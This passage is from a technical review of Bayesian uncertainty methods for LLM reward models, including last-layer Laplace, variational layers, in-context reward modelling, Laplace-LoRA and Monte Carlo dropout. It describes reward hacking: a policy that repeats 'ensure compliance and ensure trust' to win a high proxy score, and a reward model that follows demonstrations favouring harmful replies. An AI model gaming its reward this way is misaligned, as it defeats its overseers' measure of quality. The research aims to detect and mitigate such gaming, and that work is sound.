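The plug-in probability uses only the MAP estimate, so it is the same for both pairs. The second pair also differs by 3 in the feature that no comparison has tested. That adds $3^2 \times 1 = 9$ to the variance, and averaging over the posterior lowers the probability to 0.62. The posterior gives a 36% chance that the second item in this pair has the higher reward, compared with 5% for the familiar pair.

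Averaging over the posterior moves a preference probability towards 0.5 but never past it, so a last-layer Laplace approximation changes a reward model's confidence but not its accuracy on pairs. The averaged probability can also serve as a training target. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) replaces the fixed margin in the Bradley–Terry loss with a Gaussian one, so that uncertain margins have less influence on a model of each user's preferences.

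### One difference or two rewards

The variance of a margin is not the sum of the variances of the two rewards. Written out in full,

$$\text{Var}(r - r') = (z - z')^\top H^{-1} (z - z') = \text{Var}(r) + \text{Var}(r') - 2\,\text{Cov}(r, r')$$

The covariance is large when the embeddings are similar, as they often are for two replies to the same prompt. In the example, two replies with embeddings $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 4)$ have rewards with standard deviations of 5.1 and 4.7. If the errors were independent, the difference between the rewards would have a standard deviation of 6.9. But the embeddings differ by only $(1, 0)$, so the actual standard deviation is 0.63, eleven times smaller. Most of each reward's uncertainty comes from the second feature, and that uncertainty cancels because both replies have the same value for that feature.

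*RewardUQ* computes its preference bounds from the two rewards' separate intervals. It takes the highest plausible reward for one reply and the lowest for the other, and counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals don't overlap. These bounds are never narrower than bounds based on the difference in reward, and can be much wider. With *RewardUQ*'s intervals of half a standard deviation on each side, the two rewards above would be 5.3 ± 2.5 and 4.2 ± 2.4. These intervals overlap heavily, although the posterior gives a 95% probability that the first reply has the higher reward.

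The same problem affects any method that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each reply's reward. All replies to a prompt share part of their embedding, and that part can dominate every penalty, leaving the penalties nearly equal. Measuring each reply's uncertainty relative to a reference reply to the same prompt would remove the shared part.

### Dropping the weights

The weights $\omega_i$ depend on $\hat w$, which moves whenever a new label arrives. Anyone adding labels one at a time would have to recompute the whole sum after each one. According to *RewardUQ*, Das and colleagues avoided this by leaving the weights out, and *RewardUQ* does the same. A new comparison then simply adds $dd^\top$ to $H$, and the inverse has a direct update:

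$$H^{-1} \leftarrow H^{-1} - \frac{H^{-1} d\, d^\top H^{-1}}{1 + d^\top H^{-1} d}$$

For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, updating the unweighted matrix with one new comparison takes tens of millions of multiplications, while rebuilding the weighted sum for 62,000 comparisons takes about a trillion. The unweighted matrix also doesn't depend on the answers, so a program can update it as soon as it selects a question and use the result to select the next one.

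Using the unweighted sum makes the error bars too narrow. Each comparison's weight is at most 0.25, so leaving it out overstates the comparison's information at least fourfold. In the worked example, the first entry of $H$ becomes 9 instead of 2.53, and the standard deviation of the first reward weight falls from 0.63 to 0.33.

A constant correction factor would not fully fix this, because dropping the weights can also reverse which of two directions looks more uncertain. Suppose eight comparisons differ by $(1,0)$ and split four to four, while ten differ by $(0,1)$ and the first item wins them all. With the weights, the standard deviation is 0.58 for the first reward coefficient and 0.65 for the second, because the ten one-sided results show that the second coefficient is positive but leave its size less certain. Without the weights, the standard deviations are 0.33 and 0.30, so an acquisition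 function would select comparisons that test the first feature when it should test the second.

### Setting the prior

The error bar depends only on $\lambda$ in any direction that no comparison has tested. The table shows the new pair that differs by $(1, 3)$ under three priors.

| $\lambda$ | Standard deviation of margin | Plug-in probability | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.53 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
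| 1 | 3.07 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

A weak prior gives a large margin with a very wide error bar, while a strong prior shrinks the margin close to zero and narrows the error bar. The averaged probabilities for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$ are therefore similar, even though the standard deviations differ almost tenfold. A method that uses the standard deviation directly, as a penalty or to choose comparisons, is more sensitive to $\lambda$ than one that uses the averaged probability.

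One way to choose $\lambda$ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation gives an estimate of it. In the worked example, the estimates for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ differ by only 8%, so the labels barely favour one over the other. The untested feature has no effect on the estimate. That feature's error bar depends on the assumption that untested weights are about as large as the tested ones.

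The other common way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons. *RewardUQ* tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and each was best for at least one base model. This is unsurprising, since $\lambda$ only has meaning relative to the scale of the embedding. If every feature were ten times larger, $\lambda$ would have to be 100 times larger to give the same prior on rewards.

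The meaning of the penalty $\lambda$ also depends on whether the software averages or sums the loss. Many training programs average it over the $n$ comparisons, so a penalty of $\lambda$ corresponds to a prior precision of $n\lambda$. As printed, the formulas in *RewardUQ* use an averaged loss to find $\hat w$ but a summed loss for $H$, with the same $\lambda$ in both. With 62,000 comparisons, the error bars in untested directions would then be about 250 times as wide as the prior behind $\hat w$ implies. *RewardUQ* also forms its intervals by multiplying the standard deviation by 0.5 for this method, but by 2 for dropout and for ensembles of small heads. The width of the intervals therefore depends partly on tuning, and we can't read them as literal posterior probabilities.

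### Memory and computation

With a 4,096-feature embedding, $H$ takes up about 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry, and doubling the embedding's length would quadruple that. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), computing an error bar takes one forward pass through the model plus a matrix-vector product, whose number of multiplications grows with the square of the embedding's length. Here the product takes about 17 million multiplications, a fraction of a percent of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process a single token. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used a head with only about 512 weights when they applied the method to choosing comparisons.

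Keeping only the diagonal of $H$ saves nearly all the memory but discards the correlations between weights. Suppose every comparison differs by equal amounts in two features, adding 10 to all four entries of $H$. The labels then carry information about the sum of the two weights but not their difference. For a new pair that differs by $(1, -1)$, the full matrix gives a variance of 2, the same as the prior, while the diagonal alone gives 0.18.

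A large embedding also needs many comparisons. If the embedding has 4,096 dimensions, a thousand comparisons can narrow the posterior in at most 1,000 directions, and the prior alone sets the error bars in the rest.

### Frozen or trained features

Like Bayesian REX, a Bayesian last layer on frozen features cannot reward anything the features leave out, and its error bars do not show the omission. In *RewardUQ*'s comparison, a Bayesian head on a general-purpose Qwen 3 model did worse than methods that also trained the model's internal weights. The head did much better on versions of Qwen 3 that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs.

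Training the features on the same comparisons as the head creates a different problem, because a large network can fit its training labels with wide margins, which get small weights in $H$. If all 62,000 training comparisons had margins of 5, they would contribute only as much curvature as 1,650 comparisons with margins of zero and feature differences of the same size. The error bars would then depend heavily on the prior, even for familiar replies. Without the weights, they would depend little on the prior for those replies, because the sum would count every fitted label in full.

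### Variational last layers

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, proposed learning the Gaussian during training instead of deriving it from the curvature afterwards. The layer stores a mean $\bar w$ and a covariance $S$, and gradient descent adjusts both to maximise a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Their bound is for ordinary classification. The same inequality, applied to a Bradley–Terry margin, gives the objective

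$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\bar w^\top d_i - \tfrac12\, d_i^\top S\, d_i\right) - \frac{1}{n}\,\text{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\bar w, S)\,\Vert\,\text{prior}\big)$$

The first term subtracts half the variance from each training margin, which favours a narrow Gaussian in the directions that the comparisons cover. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the Gaussian is from the prior. It pulls the Gaussian towards the prior, and the two match in directions without data. Harrison and colleagues accept that their bound is not tight, but training needs no random samples, works on small batches and needs no separate pass to compute $H$. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, describes the result as essentially Bayesian logistic regression on learned features. Its experiments use the full covariance for tabular data and for CIFAR-10,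 a set of small images, and only the diagonal for ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

The features can stay frozen or train along with the last layer. Joint training can make the posterior too narrow, because flexible features can adapt to make the labels look more certain than they are. Harrison and colleagues expected this problem but found that the randomness of small-batch training prevented it. They compared the versions on two image classification tasks by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

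| Method | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| Variational layer, trained features | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Variational layer, frozen features | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Last-layer Laplace had the lowest calibration error in the table on CIFAR-10 but the highest on CIFAR-100, where it was worse than the ordinary network. The variational layers improved on the ordinary network on both datasets.

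Harrison and colleagues also classified film reviews from frozen embeddings of OPT-175B, a large language model. With small training sets, the variational layers were better calibrated than a multi-layer network on the same embeddings. This was their closest test to a language reward model, but it used labelled reviews rather than comparisons. The multi-layer baseline could overfit more easily than a linear layer, so the posterior may not explain all of the difference in calibration.

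The variational layer has the same weakness as the Laplace version. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) notes that such a classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the learned features, and that a Gaussian output cannot be skewed or heavy-tailed. It concludes that the method estimates uncertainty poorly where data are sparse.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* applies variational training to language reward models. It restricts both the features and the final weights to non-negative values and uses a prior that pushes most of them towards zero, so that a few factors explain each preference. It trains the whole language model along with the posterior. With 40,000 comparisons, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 74.2% accuracy on held-out comparisons, against 68.8% for an ordinary reward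 model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On test pairs designed so that the worse reply is longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. These gains could come from the sparse, non-negative structure as much as from the posterior, and the results do not show whether the posterior's error bars are accurate.

### A posterior from a few demonstrations

In all of these methods, new comparisons change the posterior only through more training or a new calculation of $H$. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a network to produce a posterior from comparisons placed in its input, a method they call variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM). Each comparison consists of a prompt with a chosen and a rejected reply, and the network's weights stay fixed when it processes them.

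The final layer has two outputs for each reply, a utility $u$ and an evidence score $s$. For a pair of replies, they define a Beta distribution over the probability that the first is preferred:

$$\text{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau\big), \qquad \mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2), \qquad \tau = \text{softplus}(s_1) + \text{softplus}(s_2) + 1$$

The mean $\mu$ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability. The concentration $\tau$ controls the spread, and softplus, a smooth function, keeps it positive. Hong and colleagues chose the Beta because it is conjugate to a yes-or-no label, which means that updating a Beta prior on such a label gives another Beta. The training loss rewards a high probability for the observed winner and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a uniform prior. The penalty has weight $c/N$ for $N$ demonstrations, so more demonstrations allow a more confident prediction.

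Hong and colleagues proved that this loss has a single best output for each training label, with $\tau = 2 + N/c$ and $\mu = (1 + N/c)/(2 + N/c)$. A uniform prior would give the same posterior after the same reply had won $N/c$ times. With $N = 8$ demonstrations and $c = 0.1$, that is 80 wins and a mean of 0.988. Because the optimum is finite, training does not push the margin towards infinity.

It also limits what we can learn from $\tau$. If inconsistent annotators choose the first reply only a share $p$ of the time, the same calculation gives a different best mean but the same best $\tau$, $2 + N/c$. An ideally trained network would thus output the same concentration for eight relevant demonstrations as for eight irrelevant or contradictory ones, and disagreement would affect only the mean.

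Hong and colleagues built ICRM on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and trained it with up to 16 demonstrations at a time. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can detect subtle errors and ignore style, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% with no demonstrations, so ICRM needed 64 to match it. Adding the same 64 demonstrations to the ordinary model's input lowered its accuracy to 67.8%.

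ICRM's advantage is that it can change its standard to match the demonstrations. When these favoured harmful or dishonest replies, it followed them with up to 89% accuracy, which Hong and colleagues identify as a risk of misuse. In another test, they reversed a fraction of the demonstrations and measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on moral dilemmas. The average gap between that rate and the fraction reversed fell from 0.099 with eight demonstrations to 0.076 with 64. This shows that the model's choices track the mixture of preferences in its input, but it does not test the spread of the Beta distribution.

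The KL penalty accounts for most of the improvement in this kind of calibration. On a safety dataset with 32 demonstrations, the gap was 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with demonstrations and 0.25 for the Beta version without the penalty. It fell to 0.14 with a constant penalty and 0.10 with the penalty that shrinks as $N$ grows.

Hong and colleagues also combined the two outputs into a reward for training a small model in mathematics, multiplying the utility by the softplus of the evidence score. The resulting model solved 53.8% of the MATH500 problems. Training with an ordinary reward model gave 51.4%, and rewarding only exact matches with the correct answer gave 50.4%. Raising $c$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the result to 50.2%, so the advantage depended on the strength of the penalty.

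## What does a Laplace approximation over adapter weights add?

A Bayesian last layer treats the features beneath it as correct. Laplace-LoRA relaxes that assumption by placing the same kind of Gaussian over small sets of adapter weights throughout the network. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced the method for question answering in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) and applied it to reward models a year later.

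### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a language model. A linear layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes:

$$h = W_0 a + BAa$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ compresses the input to eight numbers and $B$ turns them into a correction to the output. Together, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as $W_0$. Yang and colleagues put adapters on two matrices in each attention layer of LLaMA 2 7B and on its output layer, which came to about 6 million trainable weights.

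A full covariance matrix over 6 million weights would still have $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ entries and fill 144 terabytes, so the Gaussian needs more structure.

### Kronecker-factored curvature

Laplace-LoRA runs after ordinary training and estimates the curvature of the negative log posterior around the trained weights, which it leaves unchanged. According to *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it approximates this curvature by using the Fisher information in place of the exact second derivatives and giving each layer its own compressed block.

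For comparisons, the Fisher information has a familiar form. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the $i$-th margin, which lists how fast the margin changes as each adapter weight changes. Then

$$F = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i g_i^\top$$

with the same $\omega_i$ as before. For a linear last layer, $g_i$ is just the embedding difference $d_i$, so this is the last-layer formula extended to more weights. Unlike the exact second derivatives, $F$ can't contain negative curvature, which would imply a negative variance.

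The compression uses the structure of a linear layer, where the gradient for the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ is the input $a_j$ times the gradient at output $i$. The curvature linking two weights is therefore an average of products of two inputs and two output gradients. Kronecker factoring replaces this average with the product of two separate averages, one over inputs and one over output gradients. The matrix $A$ has 32,768 weights, so its full block would have over a billion entries. The two factors have 4,096² and 8² entries, or 16.8 million in total.

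The factored approximation can assign curvature to connections that the data never tested. Suppose one comparison activates only input 1 and output 1, and another activates only input 2 and output 2. The data test two of the four connections, each with an average curvature of 1/2. The factored version assigns 1/4 to all four, so it treats the two untested connections as partly tested. Dropping the correlations altogether did worse in practice. Yang and colleagues found that a purely diagonal Fisher matrix did not consistently improve calibration.

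Even the factored version is too big, because the larger factor is the size of the frozen matrix that LoRA was meant to avoid training. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only its main directions (ten in their appendix) and update them as each new vector arrives. With a rank-8 adapter, the comparisons can then narrow the posterior in at most 80 of the 32,768 directions for $A$, and the posterior equals the prior in the rest.

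### The prior

That makes the prior precision $\lambda$ important. Yang and colleagues chose it after training and tried both usual criteria, the marginal likelihood of the training data and the likelihood of held-out data.

They trained the adapters without weight decay in both papers, so the "MAP" weights at the centre of the Gaussian are closer to a maximum-likelihood fit, and the prior affects only the width. The relative scale of $A$ and $B$ also matters. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes no reward, but it doubles the gradients for $A$ and halves those for $B$, which changes the error bars wherever the prior determines them.

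### From weights to rewards

The last step replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

$$r_\theta(x,y) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y) + g(x,y)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. A linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, so each reward has the distribution

$$r(x,y) \sim \mathcal N\big(r_{\hat\theta}(x,y),\ \Lambda(x,y)\big), \qquad \Lambda(x,y) = g(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma\, g(x,y)$$

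where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the adapter weights. The alternative is to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the real network with each draw, but researchers commonly find that this predicts less well. One reason is that the Fisher information is the exact curvature of the linearised network, while the real network can behave quite differently at weights far from the centre.

Fitting the Gaussian ten times per run added only about 1–5% to the memory that fine-tuning needed and about 10% to the time. Using it adds more overhead because each prediction requires backpropagation through the model (*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, 2025), whereas a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights needs just a forward pass.

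### What a last layer cannot see

Suppose a reward with one feature, $r = w(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$, ended training at $w = 2$, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$. The training pairs never differed in $x_2$. A new pair differs only in $x_2$, by 3.

The feature has the same value for both items, so a posterior over $w$ alone gives their margin a mean and standard deviation of zero. That is, it assigns no uncertainty to the items being equally good. A posterior that also covers $u_1$ and $u_2$ includes the uncertainty in $u_2$. The gradient of the margin with respect to $u_2$ is $2 \times 3 = 6$, and no comparison has tested $u_2$, so with a prior precision of 1 the margin has a standard deviation of 6.

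An adapter posterior can thus flag some differences that the trained features do not capture, but not all, because it holds fixed the original weights and every layer without an adapter. Within an adapted layer, small changes to $A$ can make the layer respond to any part of its input, but they change the output only along the eight directions that $B$ already uses. Small changes to $B$ can change the output in any direction, but only in response to the eight input combinations that $A$ already computes. The posterior assigns no uncertainty to the other 99.6% of possible changes to the layer's weights. The Gaussian also describes only the neighbourhood of one trained solution, and another training run might have reached a quite different one.

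### All layers or the last one?

Yang and colleagues compared a posterior over all the adapters with one over only the output layer's adapter. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on six sets of common-sense questions with fixed answers. The table shows the average negative log probability of the right answer, where lower is better.

| Dataset | No posterior | Last layer, $\lambda$ from training data | All layers, $\lambda$ from training data | Last layer, $\lambda$ from held-out data | All layers, $\lambda$ from held-out data |
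|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small) | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande (medium) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Including all the layers, rather than only the last, helped a great deal when the prior was chosen using the training data. The advantage nearly vanished when the prior was chosen using held-out data, and the last-layer version then had the lower calibration error on three of the six datasets. The held-out runs also trained on 20% less data and stopped at a different point, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. With a well-chosen prior, the last-layer version seems to do nearly as well as the version with all the layers, at least on familiar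 questions.

Yang and colleagues also tested the model trained on OpenBookQA, with $\lambda$ from held-out data, on unfamiliar university-style questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The last-layer version again had the lower calibration error, in all four subjects. In law, its error was 15.7%, compared with 23.9% for the all-layer version. On two sets of science questions closer to the training data, the all-layer version was slightly better.

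These results are little evidence about ranking replies. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's outputs by one constant, came close to Laplace-LoRA on the same datasets, and Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, also found it often competitive. Dividing every reward by the same constant would not change which reply scores highest. To help choose among replies to a prompt, a posterior must give wider error bars to those whose predicted rewards are less reliable.

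### Choosing among 12,500 replies

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested this with best-of-n sampling. They used three models:

- a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences;
- a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, which wrote the replies;
- a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters, which learned from the gold model's labels through a LoRA adapter.

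The policy wrote two replies to each training prompt, and the gold model determined which was better. After training the proxy on these comparisons, Yang and colleagues fitted Laplace-LoRA to it. They then had the policy write 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, let the proxy select the best, and scored the selected replies with the gold model. The usual formula for the divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 8.4 nats for $n = 12{,}500$. (One version of the paper prints a plus sign, which would give 10.4.)

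They subtracted the uncertainty from each reward in one of two ways:

$$\tilde r = r_{\hat\theta} - k\sqrt{\Lambda} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde r = r_{\hat\theta} - k\Lambda$$

With no penalty, the gold score rose with $n$ and then began to fall at very large $n$. Both penalties improved the gold score considerably, especially at high divergence, where the proxy was most misleading. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, mainly at lower divergence. Laplace-LoRA on a single proxy also beat an ordinary ensemble, and an ensemble whose members each had a Laplace posterior did better still. That fits the theory, since a Laplace approximation measures the spread around one trained solution while an ensemble measures the distance between several. The paper reports these results in charts without tables, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely.

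The main charts use values of $k$ from 1 to 10. In further tests with values up to 30, the standard-deviation penalty lowered the gold score more than the variance penalty did. This may only be because the two penalties are in different units. With $k = 10$, a reply whose reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 loses 2 points under the standard-deviation penalty and 0.4 under the variance penalty. If most standard deviations are below 1, the variance penalty is weaker at the same $k$ and would need a larger $k$ to lower the gold score as much.

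### Why would a penalty help?

If the posterior were right, neither penalty could raise the expected gold score, because the reply with the highest posterior mean would already have the highest expected reward. In Laplace-LoRA, that mean is the ordinary reward. Unless the penalties worked by chance, their success implies that the ordinary reward was too high for the uncertain replies that the proxy selected. An exact posterior might have had a lower mean for those replies, but a Gaussian centred on the trained weights cannot. The experiment is therefore better evidence that high variance warns of an overestimated reward than that the posterior as a whole is accurate.

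Nor does pessimism follow from Bayes' rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives two adjusted rewards for a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point:

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The first comes from averaging over the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning, and it rewards uncertainty. The second comes from assuming that an adversary picks the reward distribution and is penalized for moving it away from the posterior. It matches the variance penalty with $k = 1/(2\beta)$, so a $k$ of 10 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.05. According to the paper, when engineers tune $k$ freely, it may be compensating for miscalibration.

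The size of $k$ also suggests a problem with the error bars. A Gaussian variable falls ten or more standard deviations below its mean with a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so that much caution would be unnecessary if the error bars were accurate. If values of $k$ near 10 are useful, the error bars are probably too narrow or too similar from one reply to the next.

### Single rewards and differences

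Both penalties use the variance of a single reward. Uncertainty common to all the replies can dominate that variance, as it can with a last-layer approximation, so the penalties could be too similar across replies. Where the shared uncertainty differs slightly between replies, a large $k$ can magnify the difference enough to cause a mistake.

Suppose reply A has a reward of 3.0 ± 2.0 and reply B has 2.6 ± 1.7, with a correlation of 0.98 between their errors. With $k = 3$, the standard-deviation penalty gives A a score of −3.0 and B a score of −2.5, so B ranks higher. But the difference between the rewards is 0.4 ± 0.48, so the posterior gives an 80% probability that A is better.

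Laplace-LoRA could avoid this problem with little extra computation by using the variance of the difference between two replies' rewards, $(g-g')^\top \Sigma\,(g-g')$. This needs only the gradients $g$ and $g'$, which the program has already computed. Yang and colleagues did not test it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* reports that the penalties in earlier work on ensembles also used the variance of each reply's own reward.

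A later method does use differences. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a kind of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. The sign of the result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes a reply more or less likely. They measure how far the reward model's weights would have to move to flip that sign, and reduce the influence of replies whose sign flips easily. For a linear last layer, the distance is

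$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage of reply $j$, $h_j$ is its feature vector and $\bar h$ is the average over the group. If the last-layer weights had independent errors of equal size, $\Delta_j$ would be proportional to the number of standard deviations between the advantage and zero. Whatever the replies share cancels.

On summarisation and instruction-following, this method had a better win rate under a gold model than variance-penalised ensembles and a last-layer uncertainty method in most settings. This is evidence from reinforcement learning that relative uncertainty is useful, but it doesn't support an adapter posterior specifically, because $\Delta_j$ ignores the training data and covers only the last layer. Ono and colleagues wanted to include all the reward model's weights, but they ran out of memory computing a separate gradient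 for each reply, even with fairly small models. Adapter gradients are far smaller, so Laplace-LoRA might be a workable compromise between using only the last layer and using all the weights.

### How far does the 2024 result reach?

The gold model both labelled the training pairs and judged the outcome. Human annotators disagree with each other and with themselves, so their labels would contain noise that a single model's labels do not. The proxy had a hundredth as many parameters as the gold model. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to overoptimise, which suggests that a penalty would help a larger proxy less. The unpenalised gold score fell only at very large $n$. Drawing 64 replies gives a divergence of about 3.2 nats, well below the 8.4 in the experiment.

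Reinforcement learning can optimise a policy much further than best-of-n can. In the paper's example of extreme overoptimisation, a policy asked to name a company that gives back to its community repeated phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure trust" until it ran out of space. The proxy scored this reply at 7.1, and the gold model scored it at −0.9. The paper's conclusion claims that Laplace-LoRA achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning, but the paper presents no results for this.

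Later studies of reward uncertainty used larger models but left Laplace-LoRA out of their comparisons. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on four public preference datasets, and its baselines included two kinds of ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compared its method with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and a variational last layer, among others. *RewardUQ* tested an ensemble of adapters instead. Hong and colleagues cite both papers by Yang and colleagues as motivation for their in-context method. None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment, with or without human labels.

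## Is Monte Carlo dropout a posterior over rewards?

Monte Carlo dropout takes a network trained with dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, and leaves dropout on during prediction, so the predicted reward varies from run to run. This gives a distribution over rewards without requiring a curvature matrix, but the distribution's width depends heavily on a setting chosen in advance and does not necessarily shrink as comparisons accumulate.

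### Dropout as variational inference

During training, dropout sets a random selection of a layer's units to zero. The pattern of zeros is called a mask, and each training example gets a new one. Since any unit may be missing, the network cannot rely on one particular combination of units. Engineers usually turn dropout off after training.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this training is already approximate Bayesian inference. Removing a unit has the same effect as setting the weights that read from it to zero. Random masks on a trained weight matrix $M$ therefore define a distribution $q$ over weight matrices:

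$$W = M\,\text{diag}(z), \qquad z_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. Variational inference looks for the $q$ closest to the true posterior, as measured by the KL divergence. Up to a constant, that means minimising

$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i, W)\big] + \text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, \text{prior})$$

The first term is the training loss averaged over masks, and dropout training estimates it by drawing one mask per example. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of $M$, which is ordinary weight decay. Someone who trains with dropout and weight decay is thus already fitting $q$ to a posterior. (In the paper, it is the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions that the network approximates.)

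To predict a reward, one runs the network several times with different dropout masks and takes the mean and variance of the outputs. To predict a preference between two options, one averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the masks.

### One mask for the whole comparison

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* tested a dropout version of its Atari method, in which each unit in the last layer had a 0.5 probability of being dropped. During training, the program drew one dropout mask for each labelled pair of games and applied it to every frame of both games. After training, it drew 50 masks and computed a policy's total reward under each, giving 50 samples for estimating a mean and a lower bound.

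The mask has to stay fixed because it stands for one candidate reward function, and the likelihood asks how probable a label is if a single candidate scored both items. To see what happens otherwise, take a linear head with weights $w = (1,1)$ and a trajectory with summed features $\Phi = (2,1)$. At a dropout rate of 0.5, software usually doubles the surviving units so that the average output stays the same. The total reward is then 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, which has a mean of 3 and a variance of 5. For a general rate $\delta$,

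$$\text{Var} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \sum_k w_k^2\, \Phi_k^2$$

Suppose the trajectory has 100 identical steps, each with features $(0.02, 0.01)$. If every step gets its own mask, the errors mostly cancel in the sum. The variance falls from 5 to 0.05 and the standard deviation from 2.24 to 0.22, so the error bar is ten times too narrow.

Using different masks for the two items makes the error bar too wide. If the items have summed features $(12, 11)$ and $(10, 10)$, they differ by $(2,1)$, and a shared mask gives a margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 2.24. Separate masks raise the standard deviation to 21.6 because uncertainty common to both items no longer cancels. Even a trajectory compared with itself would have an uncertain margin, and noise this large would overwhelm the signal from the label during training.

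### A spread that need not shrink

The variance formula contains the weights, the features and the dropout rate, but not the number of comparisons. If the fitted weights are $(1,1)$, the variance is 5 whether they were fitted to ten comparisons or ten thousand. With a Gaussian last layer, a thousand times as much data would cut the variance roughly a thousandfold in the directions the comparisons test.

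According to *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not concentrate as the data grow without limit, so it does not necessarily measure epistemic risk. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) also warns that the dropout probability in effect fixes the uncertainty in advance.

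Retraining a dropout reward model on more data does not necessarily reduce its uncertainty. Suppose all pairs differ by one unit in a single feature, and the first item wins seven times in eight. At a dropout rate of 0.5, half the masks remove the feature and predict a win probability of 0.5, whatever the feature's weight. Ignoring weight decay, the loss is lowest when the other half predict 0.875, which requires a reward margin of 1.95. The averaged prediction is therefore 0.69 and the standard deviation of the margin is 0.97, whether there are eight comparisons or eight million. With eight million, a last-layer Laplace approximation would predict 0.875, and the standard deviation of its margin would be about 0.001.

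This problem is smaller in real networks because they divide the reward among many features. If 100 features each contribute 0.03 to a margin of 3, dropout gives the margin a standard deviation of only 0.3. Training can therefore change the spread, but the change reflects how the network divides the margin among its features, not how much evidence supports the margin.

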